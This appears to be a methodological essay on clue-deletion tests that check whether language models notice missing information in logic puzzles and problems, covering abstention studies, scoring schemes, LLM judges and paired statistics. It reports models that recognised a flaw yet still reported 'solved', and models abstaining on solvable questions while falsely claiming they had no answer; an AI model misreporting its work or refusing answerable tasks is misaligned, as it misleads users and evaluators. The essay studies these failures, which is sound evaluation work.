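| Choice of clarifying question | You need to find out who owns the dog. Which question would you ask first? (a) Who lives in house 1? (b) Who owns the fish? (c) Which house does Ben live in? (d) None, because the clues already settle it. |
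| Completed grid | Who owns the dog? Reply with one completed grid giving the person and pet in each house, and no other text. |

The plain question doesn't hint that a clue is missing and is closest to ordinary use. It measures both whether the model notices the gap without being told to look and whether it then mentions it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, and that a model may recognise the gap and still give a definite answer.

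If the prompt warns that information may be missing, the test measures whether the model can find a gap when told there may be one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, gave models pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one flawed. In a set of 20 fairly standard pairs, the flaws included missing data, contradictions and impossible values. All 13 models tested on this set rejected more flawed problems when told to check for flaws and given a "flawed" status to report. Claude Opus 5 went from rejecting 8 of the 20 to rejecting 17. Nine of the 13 models still accepted every valid problem, but gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrongly rejected 8 of the 20. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when a system prompt described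 when to abstain.

The label for an abstention can also affect how often models abstain. In 30 harder pairs, where the flaws were contradictory or impossible data, each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check for anything. Both models then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12 for Opus 5 and 9 for the older Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 solved only 19 of the valid problems, down from 24. The new label may have prompted the models to look for flaws as well as report them, since most of Opus 4.8's earlier misses had not mentioned the flaw. For a puzzle, "the clues do not determine the answer" is probably a better label than "unknown" or "cannot solve", either of which could mean that the model gave up.

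Choosing a clarifying question is more demanding than abstaining, because the model has to identify a fact that would settle the answer. In the sample, only (c) helps. Ann's house is stated and the fish is hers in both solutions, but if Ben lives in house 2 the dog is Cara's, and if he lives in house 3 it is his. The list gives a lot away, though. A model that would never have thought of asking about Ben's house can find (c) by elimination. Option (d) is essential, since without it the request implies that something is missing, which would be false for the original puzzle. (QuestBench, which also has models choose a question, includes a "not sure" option.)

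A prompt that demands a completed grid leaves no room to report a missing clue, so a definite answer is poor evidence that the model missed the gap. The answer does show which solution the model would guess. A tester who needs a grid for automatic marking can add an optional line for comments, and should read what the model writes there. In Yang and Wang's study, three recent models together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Five of the 11 mentioned the correction only in the surrounding prose, so a program that reads just the structured answer would miss it.

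### What an "unknown" option does on solvable questions

An "unknown" option makes replies easy to mark, but it also leads models to abstain on questions that have an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured how often this happens in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They took 500 questions from each of two logic datasets, FLD, which a program generates, and FOLIO, which people wrote. Each question gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. Half the conclusions were true and half were false, so abstaining was never correct. Three commercial models answered the questions with only "true" and "false" as options, then with an "unknown" option added.

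| Model and dataset | Correct, two options | Correct, "unknown" added | Chose "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

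On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of questions that had an answer, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation". Adding the same option to four-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

They then varied the wording and order of the replies. Replacing the words true, false and unknown with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points for any model and dataset. Listing "unknown" first or second instead of last changed it by at most 4.1 points. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "unknown". Surprisingly, so did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

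Ling and colleagues conclude that adding a third option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. Their printed prompts don't quite support this. When they added the option, they also changed the instruction from deciding whether the hypothesis is "true or false" to deciding whether it is "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain", for FOLIO). They kept the new instruction when they replaced the third option with a random word. A model given that instruction and the options True, False and Cerulean can match Cerulean to "undetermined" by elimination. A cleaner test would have kept the original instruction and added only the random word. The comparison with four-choice questions has the same problem, because the instruction for those questions never mentioned uncertainty.

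The fall in accuracy also doesn't show clearly how much of the abstention is a mistake. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 21.6% of the FLD questions wrong, so it may have guessed on about 43% and known the other 57%. If it had replaced every guess with "unknown", its accuracy would have dropped to about 57%, close to the observed 53%. The same calculation comes within four points of the observed accuracy in all six rows of the table. Much of the fall could therefore come from models answering "unknown" where they would otherwise have guessed correctly.

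The best evidence that the models abstained on questions they could solve comes from a rerun in which the researchers made each model choose true or false on the questions it had declined to answer. The answers were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If every answer was either worked out correctly or guessed at random, about 32% were worked out. But the follow-up message also urged the model to pay more attention and said that the question could be solved by reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from a second, more careful attempt. Accuracy on the rerun also varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of the FLD questions, the highest rate in the study, and got 52.5% of those right on the rerun, hardly better than chance.

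After the models abstained, the researchers asked them whether the question had been too hard or had no determinable answer. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models replied that it had no determinable answer, although every question had one. A tester therefore can't separate justified abstentions from unjustified ones by asking the model.

Other results suggest the abstention isn't random. Models abstained again on all three repeats for 66.1% of these questions, and more often when the proof needed more steps. Training seems to contribute. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, instruction-tuned versions abstained more than untuned ones, but the gap mostly closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers also measured the score that Olmo-3-7B, an open model, gave to "unknown" at each layer. Adding the option raised the score sharply in the last layers of the version fine-tuned on example replies,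 but hardly at all in a version trained only by reinforcement learning.

There is only thin evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the correct answer remains in the model's reasoning and the later layers override it. A separate program that read the reasoning behind the abstentions found the opposite answer (37.4% of cases) almost as often as the right one (40.6%). In one printed example, Jack is "either a human or a phone", and the question is whether he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be human without being a phone, then answered "uncertain". The researchers count this as reaching the correct answer, "false", and then abstaining. But a possible case where Jack isn't an iPhone shows only that the premises don't prove he is. To reach "false", the model had to deduce that Jack is human and read "either ... or" as ruling out both. If he could be both, "uncertain"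 is correct.

A partner company hosted the models on its own machines, and according to a note in the paper, this made them perform very differently from the public versions. The percentages may therefore not hold for the models people actually use.

### Comparing abstention rates between tests

Even with these doubts, the study shows that an abstention rate means little unless we know the request that produced it. Ling and colleagues also tried 600 questions whose correct answer was "unknown", and the models chose it 85.1% of the time. They also chose it on 34.5% of solvable questions, so that much of the 85.1% might come from a general readiness to pick the option. A test with only unanswerable questions would miss this and look like a success. The models did tell the two groups apart, and the gap of about 50 points is far more informative than either rate alone.

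A low rate of "unknown" answers also doesn't mean that a model is confident in its other answers. GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of the questions right in LogiQA, a four-choice reasoning test, but chose "unknown" for just 5.6% of them. If one test of missing information uses true-or-false questions and another uses four choices, a model could appear more cautious on the first even if it detected missing information equally well on both.

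Testers should publish the full prompt, including the instruction above the options, and compare models only under the same wording. For a clue-deletion test, they should report the abstention rate on the original puzzles alongside the rate on the altered ones. They should also repeat each test. In Yang and Wang's first three runs, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 harder flawed problems, but in a fourth run with the same prompt it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its replies vary that much.

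### When any arrangement will do

Prompts for clue-deletion tests often include a sentence that changes what the test measures. In the prompts for their altered ZebraLogic puzzles, Hou and Tang tell the model that some clues have been removed, that more than one arrangement may therefore fit, and that "Any arrangement that satisfies every clue is acceptable." They end by asking for a single completed grid.

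This reveals the gap and also makes it irrelevant to the task. Without clue 3, the three-house puzzle has two possible arrangements, and since either is now a correct reply, the model doesn't have to look for a second one. A reply that the clues don't determine the dog's owner would count as invalid because it contains no complete grid, whereas a clue-deletion test would accept that reply and mark a single complete grid as wrong.

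The wording suits Hou and Tang, who wanted to see which of several correct solutions a model returns by default. But a high score under it doesn't show that a model notices missing clues, and a single grid shouldn't be counted as a guess the model failed to disclose. Asking "Who owns the dog?" avoids the problem, although it still implies that there is an answer.

### Is it a mistake to guess?

That presupposition leads to the main objection to these tests. A logic puzzle conventionally has one solution, and people who leave something out usually want help anyway, so a model that fills the gap with a likely assumption may be helping a careless author. Some of the corrections in Yang and Wang's study look like this kind of help. Eight of the 11 came from problems about a beam, where one gauge reading contradicted the rest of the data. The models told the reader they had ignored that reading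 and solved the problem without it, much as an engineer might.

The objection is weaker for grid puzzles. The convention that a puzzle has one solution gives a solver reason to think a clue is missing, but it doesn't help the solver choose between the remaining arrangements. A model that names Cara when clue 3 is missing has made an arbitrary assumption, and half of the possible repairs to the puzzle would make that answer wrong. Famous puzzles are an exception, because a model might recognise one and restore the missing clue from memory. That could be very helpful, provided the model mentions the clue it has added.

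A tester can also make a wrong reply harder to blame on an unclear request by stating the rules: "Use only the clues as written. If they allow more than one answer, say so." *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction on familiar problems with one condition changed. In one problem, two cars drive away from each other instead of towards each other, and the question is still when they will meet. In case models were treating the change as a typing error, the researchers added a statement that the problems were correct and an instruction to follow the literal wording. The average score on the altered text problems rose by only about five points and stayed 47 points below the score on the originals, so mistaking the changes for typing errors explained little of the failure. However, the models were from early 2025 and most of the altered problems did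 have a solution, so the result is weak evidence about how current models handle missing clues.

The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%, and it made some models so literal that they disputed what "fair" meant when asked whether a game was fair. A clue-deletion test couldn't use that wording, because telling the model that the problem is correct suggests that it has an answer.

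The other part of the reply is to give credit for more than a bare refusal. A conditional answer, such as "If Ben lives in house 2, the dog is Cara's; if he lives in house 3, it is his", helps the user more than "unknown" does. "Assuming Ben lives in house 2, the dog is Cara's" is less complete, but the user can see the assumption and correct it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* gives 1 point for a clarifying question, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for abstaining. A stated assumption loses 0.3 and a silent guess loses 1. The paper presents these values as a ranking of preferences, and a tester who accepts the cooperative defence could reasonably give a stated assumption positive credit. It is also debatable whether a clarifying question should score higher than a conditional answer in a test where nobody will answer the question.

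If the instructions require a model to report when the answer is undetermined, and allow conditional answers, then a model that replies "Cara" without mentioning the missing information cannot be excused as trying to be cooperative. But such instructions also reveal what to look for, so the test no longer shows what the model would do for a user who simply forgot a clue.

A model that silently guesses under the plain question may have seen the gap and answered anyway, out of a habit of answering puzzles in the expected form, so the guess doesn't prove that it failed to notice. The guess is still unhelpful, because the user can't tell that Ben was equally possible. Running both wordings on the same pairs helps explain the guess. A model that guesses under both probably can't find the gap, or can't act on it. If it guesses only under the plain question, it can find the gap when told to look,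 but the tester still doesn't know whether it looked the first time.

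## Scoring the replies

A reply without a definite answer may help the user a lot or hardly at all, and scoring replies only as "answered" or "abstained" misses this difference. The Missing-Premise Benchmark, published with *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sorts replies into five categories. The table applies them to the three-house puzzle with clue 1 deleted. Without that clue, Cara owns the dog if Ann lives in house 1, but Ann owns it if she lives in house 3.

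| Category | Example reply to "Who owns the dog?" | Training value | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | Cara. | −1 | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | Assuming Ann lives in house 1, Cara. | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | The clues don't determine who owns the dog. | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | Cara if Ann lives in house 1, Ann if she lives in house 3. | 0.6 | 75 |
| Request for the missing premise | Which house does Ann live in? | 1 | 100 |

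The training values belong to a training method published with the benchmark. The order of the categories and the distances between them are both judgements about what is useful to a user. The distances matter because the two scales can rank the same models differently. For example, a model that asks for the missing fact on 55 puzzles out of 100 and guesses silently on the other 45 gets a benchmark score of 55, while a model that always abstains gets 50. With the training values, the first model averages 0.1 and the second averages 0.3.

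Models that behave differently can get the same average score. GPT-5 had the highest score in the paper's comparison, 20.07. It could have scored about that by asking for the missing premise in a fifth of its replies and guessing in the rest, or by stating an assumption in four fifths of its replies. Testers should therefore publish the number of replies in each category.

Some replies don't fit neatly into any of the five categories. "Ben" is wrong in every solution that remains without clue 1, so it is both a reasoning error and a silent guess. "Ann or Cara" falls between an abstention and a conditional answer. A conditional answer can also be false, for instance if it says Ben has the dog when Ann lives in house 1, so a solver should check each branch.

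Some replies never finish. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, stopped each reply at 10,000 tokens (word fragments). On unanswerable mathematics problems, the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 16.9% of the time, gave an unsupported answer 27.8% of the time, and reached the token limit the remaining 55.3% of the time. A test that records only whether the model abstained would group the last two outcomes together, making it look as if the model made up an answer about five times out of six.

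### Where the benchmark's problems come from

The benchmark started from solvable problems in mathematics, logic and everyday arithmetic. A language model split each problem into background, conditions and question, then drew its solution as a graph with arrows from the conditions to the conclusions they support. The model then removed or blurred a condition on the path to the answer, rewrote the text so that it still read naturally, and recorded what was missing.

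An automatic filter then discarded problems that still had an answer. To test the filter, human experts labelled 556 candidate problems, and it agreed with them on 93.0%. Of the problems it passed as unanswerable, 5.6% had an answer. The same filter screened 120,000 training problems, so if those resemble the 556, roughly 6,700 of them are solvable. The same error rate would do more harm in the benchmark, where a model would lose marks for solving a solvable problem, so three experts with graduate degrees checked the benchmark's items. The 93.0% applies only to the filter's judgments of problems, not to a program's scoring of replies.

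The paper describes each altered problem as having a single gap, but some printed examples are missing much more. In one original problem, five girls sit in a row. Rekha is between Shalini and Neetu, and two more clues place Pooja and Neha. Together, the clues put Rekha in the middle. The altered version omits the clues about Pooja and Neha and states only that Rekha "is sitting with" Shalini and Neetu. These changes make the gap easier to spot than a single deletion would.

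The benchmark score also covers only the altered problems. A model that asked for a missing premise every time would score 100, even if it couldn't solve any problems. The paper's separate test sets measure ordinary problem-solving. They show whether a model has become worse overall, but not how it treats the original and altered versions of the same problem.

### One hundred matched pairs

Suppose three systems each take 100 matched pairs. For simplicity, a reply to an altered copy succeeds if the system abstains.

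| System | Originals solved | Abstentions on originals | Abstentions on altered copies | Average success rate | Pairs right on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 60 | 70% | 40 to 60 |

B has a higher average score than A, even though it solves no puzzles. Counting only the pairs in which a system handles both the original puzzle and the version with a deleted clue correctly avoids this problem, since A and B both get zero. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used this count for questions about images and called it dual accuracy. Dual accuracy can't be higher than the success rate on the original puzzles, so a low score may just mean that the puzzles are too hard.

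The number of pairs C gets right depends on which copies it abstains on. If all 60 abstentions are on copies of puzzles that C solved, 60 pairs are right. At the other extreme, C abstains on the copies of all 20 puzzles it failed to solve and on only 40 of the other 80, so 40 pairs are right. That would suggest that C abstains when a puzzle is hard rather than when a clue is missing. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) also reports the harmonic mean of the two success rates, a kind of average that is zero whenever either rate is zero. A and B score zero on this measure, and C scores 69% in both cases because it solves 80 puzzles and abstains on 60 copies either way.

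The tester therefore has to record results pair by pair. The usual layout, as in *Twin Worlds* (2026), counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, which loses the link between the two versions. A table like this one, with invented figures for C, keeps it:

| C's reply to the original | Abstains on the copy | Answers the copy | Total |
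|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Abstains | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Here C is right on both versions in 52 pairs, or 65% of the puzzles it can solve. In 6 pairs C abstained even with every clue present, so the deletion can explain at most 54 of its 60 abstentions. The totals alone put this limit between 50 and 60, because C abstained on 10 originals. In another 4 pairs C abstained on the complete puzzle and answered the incomplete one. A missing clue is unlikely to cause that change, so some of the 54 changes in the expected direction are probably due to chance as well.

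### Abstaining too often

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. The rate is 0% for A, 100% for B and 10% for C. For puzzles, the count should include conditional answers and needless requests for information. For example, a model that asks where Ann lives when clue 1 gives her house has misread the puzzle.

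Replies that say "I couldn't solve this" should be counted separately from those that say "the clues don't determine the answer." Both leave the user without an answer, but only the second makes a false claim about a solvable puzzle. Models abstain on some unaltered olympiad puzzles, so replies to the original puzzles need the same separation, even when the puzzles come from a trusted source. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* that Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, abstained on 38.5% of altered competition problems but also on 11.5% of the originals.

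Some common summary scores barely penalise over-abstention. One is precision, which *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) defines as the share of abstentions that are appropriate. B's precision is 50%, since half its 200 abstentions are on altered copies, and C's is 86%. Another is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the abstention rate on altered copies. B's F1 score of 67% is almost as high as C's 71%, even though B solves nothing and C solves 80 puzzles.

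Before comparing two versions of a model, it helps to set a limit on how much accuracy the new version may lose on ordinary questions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) accepts a new version only if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy on ordinary questions stays above −1 percentage point and the interval for the change in abstention on unsolvable questions stays above zero.

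### Why the original answer key misleads

Reusing the original puzzle's answer key to score the altered copies penalizes models for abstaining when information is missing. Suppose each of the 100 altered questions has two possible answers and A picks one at random. The original solution still fits the remaining clues, so A matches the key about 50 times. C answers only 40 questions, so it matches the key at most 40 times. Its 60 abstentions count as errors, and it scores lower than A.

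Subtracting a fixed share for luck would not correct the score, because models don't guess evenly among the remaining solutions. On ZebraLogic puzzles with four solutions left, Hou and Tang found that the solution a model gave most often made up 65 to 78% of its valid replies, compared with about 35% if it had chosen evenly. A model that hadn't noticed the missing clues would therefore get a high score if its most frequent solution was the original one, and a low score otherwise.

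If the remaining clues don't settle the question, a reply that answers it without qualification should fail, whichever owner it names. Recording whether the answer matches the original key is still useful, and Fan and colleagues label matching and non-matching replies separately. Frequent matches on a published puzzle may mean that the model has memorised it, although the model could also tend to give that solution for some other reason.

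*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) more broadly criticizes marking schemes that give no credit for "I don't know", since guessing then can't lower a model's score. It proposes that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. A confidence threshold suits questions of fact better than puzzles. Without clue 1, a model that treated the three solutions as equally likely would be 67% confident in "Ann", which is enough to answer if the threshold is 60%. A deletion test needs the stricter rule that a model should answer only if the clues settle the answer.

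### Checking that the reply names the right gap

A model can correctly answer "There is not enough information" to the puzzle without clue 1 even if it hasn't found what is missing. Liu and colleagues asked for a reason with each abstention and compared it with a reference explanation written by GPT-4o. The reasoning model Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the unanswerable problems and gave the right reason on 48.2%, so about one abstention in nine lacked a correct explanation.

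That loss is fairly small, but it may be larger where there are more details to get wrong. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether models can find gaps in research plans that would stop somebody carrying them out. Most of the correct verdicts came with explanations that failed at least one criterion. The paper separates replies that name a gap close to the real one from those that name an unrelated gap or stay vague, and a puzzle tester could use the same categories.

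Requiring the reply to name the deleted clue would be too strict for puzzles, because other information can also settle the answer. When clue 1 is missing, "Who owns the fish?" is a good request because the dog is Cara's if Ann has the fish, and Ann's if Ben or Cara has it. "Who owns the cat?" is weaker, since the answer "Ben" would leave the dog with either Ann or Cara. A solver can check a request by adding each possible answer to the clues and seeing whether that settles who owns the dog. A reply can also prove that information is missing by giving two complete arrangements with different dog owners, which a program can verify without judging any prose.

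*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* scores noticing missing information separately from abstaining. Before any extra training, the model Qwen3-30B abstained on only 21.1% of underspecified questions, though on 52.9% of them it recognised in its reasoning that information was missing. The mark should depend on the final answer, because that is what the user relies on, and noticing should be recorded in a separate column.

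### Can a language model mark the replies?

A program can score multiple-choice replies, but testers usually use another language model to judge free text. The evidence mostly suggests that these judges are reliable, though it varies with the judge and the task. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents should refuse to act, three people labelled 200 replies, and the judge disagreed with their majority on 4. In a second round with outside annotators, it disagreed on 2 of 80. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 replies in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

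When the judge and people disagree, the judge tends to be the one that counts a reply as an abstention. This was true of all 4 disagreements in the first *AgentAbstain* round and 10 of the 16 in *Over-Searching*. *Over-Searching* considers this bias acceptable because it doesn't favour any model. In a deletion test, it would make models look more careful on the altered copies and more over-cautious on the originals. It should distort the difference between the two abstention rates less than either rate alone, which is another reason to report the difference.

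A judge that agrees with human labels on whether a reply abstains may still confuse finer categories. *DeclineCraft* (2026) warns of this in its own judge, because its main score depends on telling replies that admit uncertainty from replies that deny the question's premise. The Missing-Premise Benchmark's check is more relevant here because it used all five categories. GPT-5 was the judge, and human labels agreed with it on about 98% of sampled replies from GPT-5 itself and 95% of those from a large Qwen3 model, so it didn't much favor its own replies, at least in that sample.

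The judge needs instructions for handling replies that change direction. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of unsolvable mathematics problems in several languages, the judge must classify the solver's final position and ignore whether the problem is solvable. The study's "solved" label also covers incomplete calculations and failed attempts, so a tester who wants to count unfinished replies separately needs another label.

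Whatever the instructions, people should label a sample of replies that includes enough abstentions. If only 5% of replies abstain, a judge that never reports an abstention will agree with people 95% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing their judge by labelling 300 replies selected to include questions that did and did not call for abstention, and replies that an earlier judge had and had not classed as abstentions. Repeating the judging also helps. Fan and colleagues found one judging step "not very stable", so they ran it three times and took the median.

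With grid puzzles, the judge only needs to extract which owner the reply names, under what conditions, and which fact the reply asks for. A solver can do the rest of the scoring. Shuffling originals and altered copies together and hiding which is which prevents the judge from leaning towards the expected label.

### Small samples and paired tests

Deletion tests are often small because each pair of puzzles takes work to check. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that a small test set can reliably detect only large differences between models. Across 40 comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that analyses matching the two models' results on each item needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than analyses treating the results as unrelated.

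The standard method for comparing two models on the same puzzles is McNemar's test, from 1947. Puzzles that both models get right, or both get wrong, can't show which is better, so the test uses only those that exactly one model solved. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven, in either direction. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two cases in which one model is right on 99.7% of 10,000 items and the other on 99.6%. In the first case the split is 11 to 1, which gives a probability of about 0.6%. In the second it is 25 to 15, which gives about 15%. Although the accuracies are the same in both cases, only the first is good evidence that the models differ.

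When the models disagree on only a few puzzles, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this for fewer than 25 disagreements and uses an approximation otherwise. A very small test can establish only a large difference between models. If two models disagree on 12 of 48 puzzles, for example, the split must be at least 10 to 2, a gap of 17 percentage points, to fall below the customary 5% level.

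The same test works for one model's matched pairs, with abstention in place of success. In the invented table for C, 54 pairs changed from an answer to an abstention when the clue was deleted and 4 changed the other way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test with five pairs can never reach the 5% level, because even if all five change in the expected direction, a fair coin would give five identical results 6.25% of the time. With six pairs, that probability falls to about 3%, so six changes in the same direction would be enough.

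These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs made by deleting different clues from the same puzzle are not independent, and neither are repeated runs of one pair. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* addresses a similar problem, several questions about one image, by drawing 2,000 random samples of images, keeping each image's questions together, and measuring how much the result varies. A puzzle tester can do the same by sampling the original puzzles and keeping all the copies and runs of each one together.

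## Results on logic and language puzzles

Four studies of logic and language puzzles each carry out part of a clue-deletion test. QuestBench withholds a fact and tests whether the model can identify the question that would recover it. A study of linguistics-olympiad puzzles deletes one example from each puzzle. QMFOL mixes undetermined conclusions with settled ones, and HardcoreLogic makes puzzles contradictory. The best scores on incomplete problems range from under 50% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tasks rather than between the models.

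### Asking for the missing fact

Li and colleagues ran the QuestBench experiments between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are history by now. The logic problems are about an imaginary person called Alice. Each gives some rules, a few facts and a question about one of her properties, and the model has to ask about another property that would settle the answer. Here is a small problem of the same kind:

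1. If Alice is smart and worried, she is pleasant.
2. If Alice is pleasant and strange, she is worried.
3. If Alice is jittery, she is pleasant.

Alice is smart and strange. Is she pleasant?

The facts don't settle whether Alice is pleasant, but either answer to "Is Alice worried?" would. If she is worried, then by rule 1 she is pleasant. If she isn't, she can't be pleasant, because by rule 2 she would then be worried. "Is Alice jittery?" is a tempting wrong choice, since a yes would settle the matter through rule 3 but a no would leave it open. The model therefore has to check both possible answers to a question, and for a no to "Is Alice worried?" it has to use rule 2 backwards.

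The real problems are much larger, averaging 38 properties and 48 rules. To build one, Li and colleagues searched backwards from "yes" and from "no" for sets of facts that would prove each answer. They chose a "yes" set and a "no" set that conflicted on only one property, withheld that property, and gave the model all the other facts from both sets. In the small problem, "smart" and "worried" prove that Alice is pleasant, while "strange" and "not worried" prove that she isn't, so the model gets "smart" and "strange". Finally, they checked that the remaining facts didn't already settle the question.

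The planning problems are about stacking blocks. The model sees part of the starting arrangement and a goal, and has to pick the one further fact that would determine the shortest sequence of moves. Some need no further fact, because every possible start leads to the same moves, and the right choice is then "No questions needed". The mathematics problems are school word problems with one number removed. These are the scores without worked examples or an added instruction to reason step by step:

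| Model | Logic | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |

A score of 50% is well above chance on the logic and planning problems. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a random choice would be right about one time in seven on the logic problems and one time in thirty on the planning problems. Still, the logic problems are easy for a computer. A simple search program solved 99.8% of them when it followed the rules up to ten steps from the question, but only 39.0% when it stopped after three. The mathematics problems are far smaller, with three or four variables on average, which probably explains most of the difference between the columns.

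A model might choose the wrong question just because it is bad at this kind of reasoning. To check, Li and colleagues had the models solve the problems with the missing fact restored, then rescored their choice of question on only the problems they could solve. This test did not include o1-preview. On planning, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it still chose the wrong question on nearly half of the problems it could solve when complete.

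Scores on the logic problems hardly changed after filtering. The paper takes this as a sign that good reasoning may not be enough for asking good questions, but the filter removed almost no problems. It kept a problem if the model got at least one complete version right. Many problems had several versions, and every answer was yes or no, so a model could pass the filter by guessing. GPT-4o got 51.9% of the complete logic problems right, about chance, and all 1,150 of its problems passed.

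The average scores are better evidence for the same conclusion. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 88.6% of the complete logic problems correctly, but chose a useful question on only 34.6% of the incomplete ones. Some of that gap must come from luck, since guessing yes or no is much easier than guessing one property out of 38, but I don't expect luck to account for all of it.

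Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". Of the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% of all the planning problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. The models used the reply more on the logic problems. There, giving the right number of "not sure" replies at random would produce an F1 score of 42. Gemini scored 61, Claude 57 and GPT-4o 36.

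The planning prompt may explain part of this. It offered "not sure" as an answer if the model was unsure of the plan, but didn't mention that facts might be missing. The problems were also written in PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, which by convention treats any fact not listed in the starting state as false. A model that applied this closed-world assumption had little reason to be unsure.

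Noticing that a problem lacked information was only weakly related to knowing what information was needed. Across models and problems, the correlation was 0.09 on logic and 0.11 on planning, where 1 would be a perfect match. A test that scores only abstention is therefore a poor measure of whether a model would ask the right question.

### Deleting one example from an olympiad puzzle

A program generated QuestBench's logic problems, while *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used published puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. A "Rosetta Stone" puzzle gives phrases in one of these languages with their English translations, then asks for translations of new phrases. Its clues are examples rather than statements, but deleting one can still remove information that a question needs.

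The study covers 53 puzzles in 52 languages, with an average of 16 examples each. Every puzzle has two altered copies, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the example that the most questions seem to depend on.

Majmudar and Filatova find that example with a Question Damage Score. They treat anything between two spaces as a word, and look for words that appear in only one example. An example's score is the number of questions that contain at least one of its unique words, either in the question or in its official answer. A puzzle is robust if every example scores zero, and fragile otherwise. By this measure, 46 of the puzzles are fragile and 7 are robust.

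A solver can prove that a deletion leaves a grid puzzle's answer undetermined, but the Question Damage Score only matches words. The paper's own illustration shows how much this difference matters. It uses a 2013 puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, with six examples and eight questions. The third example is "samano tathāgato hoti", meaning "The philosopher is enlightened". It is the only example that contains *hoti*, "is", which two questions need. One asks solvers to translate "rājo gāmassa devo hoti" into English, and the other asks them to translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali. Majmudar and Filatova count both as unanswerable without the third example.

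A good solver could probably still answer both questions. The puzzle separately lists the words for king, god and village, and another example shows that the ending *-assa* marks a possessor. The sentence in the first question therefore reads "king, village's, god, *hoti*". The solver can easily guess that *hoti* means "is" and then use the word in the other answer.

Applied literally, the score also counts a third question, which asks for the Pali translation of "The philosopher sits down". The answer needs *samano*, which appears only in the deleted example. But the solver can construct the word, because another example has *samane*, "philosophers", and the remaining examples show that a singular subject ends in *-o*.

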